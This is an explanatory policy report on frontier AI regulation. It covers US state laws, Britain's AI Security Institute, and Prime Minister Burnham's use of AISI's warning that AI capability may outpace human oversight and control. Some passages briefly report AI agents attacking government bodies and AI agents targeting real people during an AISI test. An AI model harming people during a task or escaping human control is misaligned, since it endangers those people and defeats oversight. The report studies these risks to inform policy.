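In the United States, the most important binding rules for frontier developers have come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must disclose in the report how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar transparency rules and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

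Neither law, as signed, gives state officials a right to test a model. Both laws make it harder for a developer to conceal an incident or ignore its own published policy, but officials still depend on what the developer writes.

Some members of Congress want binding rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers to join a federal testing programme before deploying advanced systems. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Both proposals go much further than President Trump's June order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

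### What medicines, aircraft and cars can teach

Supporters of a legal duty often ask why a frontier model should face fewer checks than a new drug. The table shows the usual arrangements, using the American rules for cars.

| Product | Who tests it | What the maker must prove before sale | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The company runs trials and the regulator checks the data | That the drug works for a stated use and its benefits outweigh its risks | A model has thousands of uses and may change after release |
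| Aircraft | The manufacturer, under the regulator's supervision | That the design meets detailed safety standards | Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, but not how often a model will misbehave |
| Cars | The manufacturer, while the agency tests some cars itself | Nothing to an official; it certifies the car itself | The agency relies on recalls, which don't work on published weights |

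In all three industries, the manufacturer does most of the testing. AISI's arrangement is unusual because a government body does much of the testing and the developer doesn't have to prove anything to it. If AISI finds nothing, or runs out of time, the release goes ahead.

Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe would be the biggest change, and the comparison with medicines is weakest here. A clinical trial can measure how often a drug harms people like its future patients. AI evaluations can't prove that a model is safe, so a regulator that demanded such proof would have to block every powerful model or accept weak evidence. It could more sensibly require proof of something testable, such as that the safeguards withstood a set number of hours of attack by an independent red team.

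A regulator with too few experts ends up relying on the company's, which should worry the AI Office. American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

AI models differ from cars in what can be done after a mistake. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said, as quoted in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). That is true of models with published weights, but less so of closed ones. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June, although withdrawing a model can't undo what people have already done with it.

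Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) inquiry in February that AI "is not medicine" and is much more like the internet, which governments mostly regulate by acting after something goes wrong. He is right that both have many uses. But unlike the internet, each frontier model has an owner that decides when to release it, so officials know whom to ask and when a check would be useful.

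### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how companies would behave, and evidence could help settle it. Supporters of the voluntary system expect compulsion to make developers less open. Since August 2026 the same companies have dealt with both the EU's AI Office, which can fine them, and Britain's AISI, which can't. If OpenAI gives AISI a version of a model without refusals but sends the AI Office only a carefully worded letter, that would support Narayan, though the AI Office's small technical staff could also explain the difference. Neither institution publishes enough for outsiders to compare what companies give them.

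The two sides also disagree about whether a law would lead developers to keep models out of Britain. That probably depends on how much the law demanded. A company that already lets AISI test its models would lose very little if testing became compulsory, but it might well skip a small market where officials could delay a launch indefinitely.

People also disagree about what developers do after a bad test result. If they fix every serious flaw that AISI reports, a power to block releases would add burden and little safety. If they sometimes release a model with those flaws unfixed, giving AISI access isn't enough to protect the public. AISI presumably knows how often this happens, and a parliamentary committee could ask for the figures in confidence.

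On the present evidence, there is a good case for a narrow British law requiring any company that sells frontier models in the country to give AISI notice and enough time to test them. It would mainly affect companies that have not volunteered to do this. The case for a law requiring official approval of each release is weaker, because no institute yet has tests good enough to make its approval reliable. Neither law would solve the problem of models that the United States withholds from other countries.

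## Do the institutes' findings change government policy?

On Saturday 28 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about how fast AI was improving. On Sunday AISI's two directors sent him a four-page letter on the same subject. On Monday he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. No other British prime minister has used the institute's advice so openly, but it is hard to tell how much difference the advice made, because he had spoken to the companies before the letter was sent.

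### What the directors wrote

De Zoete and Burnikell warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Better models can do more of this research, which in turn produces better models. Researchers would call this cycle recursive self-improvement if it needed no people.

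The directors called how far this might go "highly uncertain", and used the same words about their main conclusion, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The primer adds that progress could also slow down. The directors were firmer about safety techniques. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that these have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be good enough for much more capable systems. According to Self, the directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

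AISI's own measurements support part of this. The length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). A five-month doubling time means about 5.3-fold growth in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at eight months. The strongest models released since February are improving even faster.

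But hacking is a different skill from AI research, and AI companies hold the best evidence on how much AI speeds up that research. They choose what to show. At the hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

### What Burnham told MPs

According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham quoted both of the directors' statements of uncertainty. He then went a little further than the passages he had read, saying the prospect of recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes those words to AISI's letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment between two quotations.

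He proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China:

1. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
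4. AI should serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November, though he accepted that some safeguards might be needed sooner. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

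Most of this is general enough for a developer to accept without changing much. The third principle could be the exception, because Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. That would let them see models during training and internal use, which testers with early access before a release often can't do. None of the four principles would ban or limit the use of AI to build AI.

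### What else was pushing him

Burnham told the committee that AISI, talks with the AI companies and conversations with other leaders had led to his intervention. He said people in the companies had told him intervention was needed because even they were worried about the pace. A prime minister might well find that more persuasive than a letter from his own officials. But the companies have an interest in what form the intervention takes, and an international compact is a more distant prospect for them than a British law.

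Cyberattacks were a more immediate pressure. In the week before the hearing, an attack had taken services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still going on. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise would be alarming if it reflected an increase in attacks, but he gave no totals, and victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. Breese noted in October that AI agents had reportedly carried out or attempted attacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States.

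Some MPs and peers had been pressing Burnham since September. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", meaning AI far beyond human ability. On 11 September more than 70 of them, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement through the G20. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter, and the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Lawmakers in the United States also proposed a ban (Perrigo (2026), *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

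The pressure continued through the autumn. On 13 October former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Later that month the Welsh MP Ben Lake secured a Commons debate to call for binding rules on superintelligent AI, according to Mansfield's *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026).

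The 70 parliamentarians got something like their second request. On 22 September, 11 days after their letter, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham planned to broker a global AI agreement. They may have influenced him, but any country taking over the G20 needs a theme, and Britain had already led an international effort on AI safety in 2023. They did not get the ban. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement. Copyright holders can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, which is different from the state forbidding the training.

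Public opinion is the hardest of these pressures to measure. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in salience since he took office in July, but that is a politician's impression. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll on slowing AI development was part of the American debate and is little evidence of what British voters think. To show that opinion moved Burnham, pollsters would need to have asked comparable samples of British adults the same question before and after the summer. The wording would matter too, since people who support a ban on superintelligence might oppose a delay to a medical tool.

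### Words, money, diplomacy and law

An institute can influence ministers' statements, spending, international negotiations and legislation. The table shows the government's position on each before and after the letter.

| Kind of influence | Before 29 November 2026 | From then to early December |
|---|---|---|
| What ministers say | AI poses national security risks but may also make Britain safer | AI is approaching a "dangerous tipping point" |
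| What they spend | £500 million more for frontier testing and cyber defence | No further sum announced |
| What they negotiate | A plan for a G20 agreement on AI | Four principles, with proposed standards from AISI to follow |
| What they make law | Existing regulators should deal with AI | No AI bill; a promised review of cyber rules for government services |

The evidence is strongest for an effect on what politicians say. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in September Burnham answered a question about AI by balancing the risks to national security against the "solutions" AI might offer. By the end of November he was quoting AISI on loss of control. The letter probably affected his wording, though Byrne noted at the hearing that the urgent debate of the past month had been about companies using AI to improve AI anyway.

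AISI's influence on ministers' words was clearer in April. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any other model it had assessed. Ministers wrote the letter the week after Anthropic announced the model, when the public could not use it, so without AISI they would have had to take Anthropic's word for how capable it was. But not every new warning comes from AISI. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Narayan advised people on 2 December to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks, and the attack on the benefits department is a simpler explanation for that advice than AISI's findings.

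The letter can't have caused the £500 million, because the money was already in the Budget. AISI's earlier test results may have helped to justify the funding. It covers testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and comes on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The Prime Minister's Office did not give a breakdown, so AISI could receive very little, or enough to ease the pressure on its flat budget.

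Burnham had announced his international plan two months before the letter, so AISI's influence is over its content. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The first draft often shapes a negotiation because other governments have to argue against it. But Burnham's plan faces American reservations, China's own ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos (2026). Three weeks earlier, the United States had declined to sign the Paris Declaration, which covered similar topics, even though it was not binding. Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump, perhaps to make the principles easier for Washington to accept.

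There is almost no sign that the institutes' findings have influenced legislation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action, mainly over discrimination, privacy and difficulty getting redress. The government's reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, having received AISI's warning, Burnham indicated that countries should agree common principles before Britain passed an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He set no timetable for a bill, and within a week the business secretary had rejected a law requiring tests before release.

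The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will tighten security rules for health, energy and water services, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham promised an amendment after the benefits attack, but the amendment only commits the government to reviewing whether the bill should cover the government's own services. The bill mostly deals with the potential victims of an attack, and Burnham admitted that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

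### Did ministers need the advice or the cover?

A sceptic would say that Burnham had already made his decision and wanted an expert body to endorse it. He had a G20 plan before the letter arrived, and he can hardly have worked out four principles and a Cabinet committee in the day after it came. The Prime Minister's Office says he asked AISI to publish the letter. He had also been talking to AISI for days, so on this view the letter was written more to explain his change of tone to everyone else than to inform him.

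That is probably right about the letter but not about AISI. Advisers usually persuade a minister in conversation, long before anyone drafts something for publication, so the letter's date is a poor guide to when AISI had its effect. Until the end of September Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. AISI's message has also changed with its results. In December 2025, when the government announced AISI's first trends report, it said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The following summer AI agents targeted real people during one of AISI's tests. AISI told a government without an AI bill that current safety techniques may not be enough, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wrote what suited ministers.

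The second sceptical argument, that expert bodies help governments to postpone regulation, has more support. Ministers can cite AISI as proof that they are acting, and its next report as a reason to wait. At Labour's autumn conference Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The G20 plan could now delay a bill until after the November 2027 summit. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would be about five times today's by then.

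But published findings also help people who want a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but argued that it was not enough, partly because nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that the four principles echoed the committee's report. MPs can use AISI's findings this way only because AISI publishes them, whereas the American centre has stopped releasing evaluations of American models.

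AISI's defenders reply differently, arguing that a government must have advice it trusts before a crisis because it can't build a team of experts during one. The UK government made this case in 2023, writing that the institute should ensure Britain was not "caught off guard". Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with creating a "global asset" that was helping "in this particular moment". Without AISI, he would have gone into the hearing relying mostly on what Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that weekend.

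This is a good reason to keep AISI, but it doesn't show that ministers follow its advice when they have something to lose by doing so. Burnham risked little by calling for a global agreement, since he had already promised one. The evidence of influence would be much stronger if AISI had persuaded him to delay a model that British businesses wanted, or to introduce a bill that the companies opposed, but there is no public record of either.
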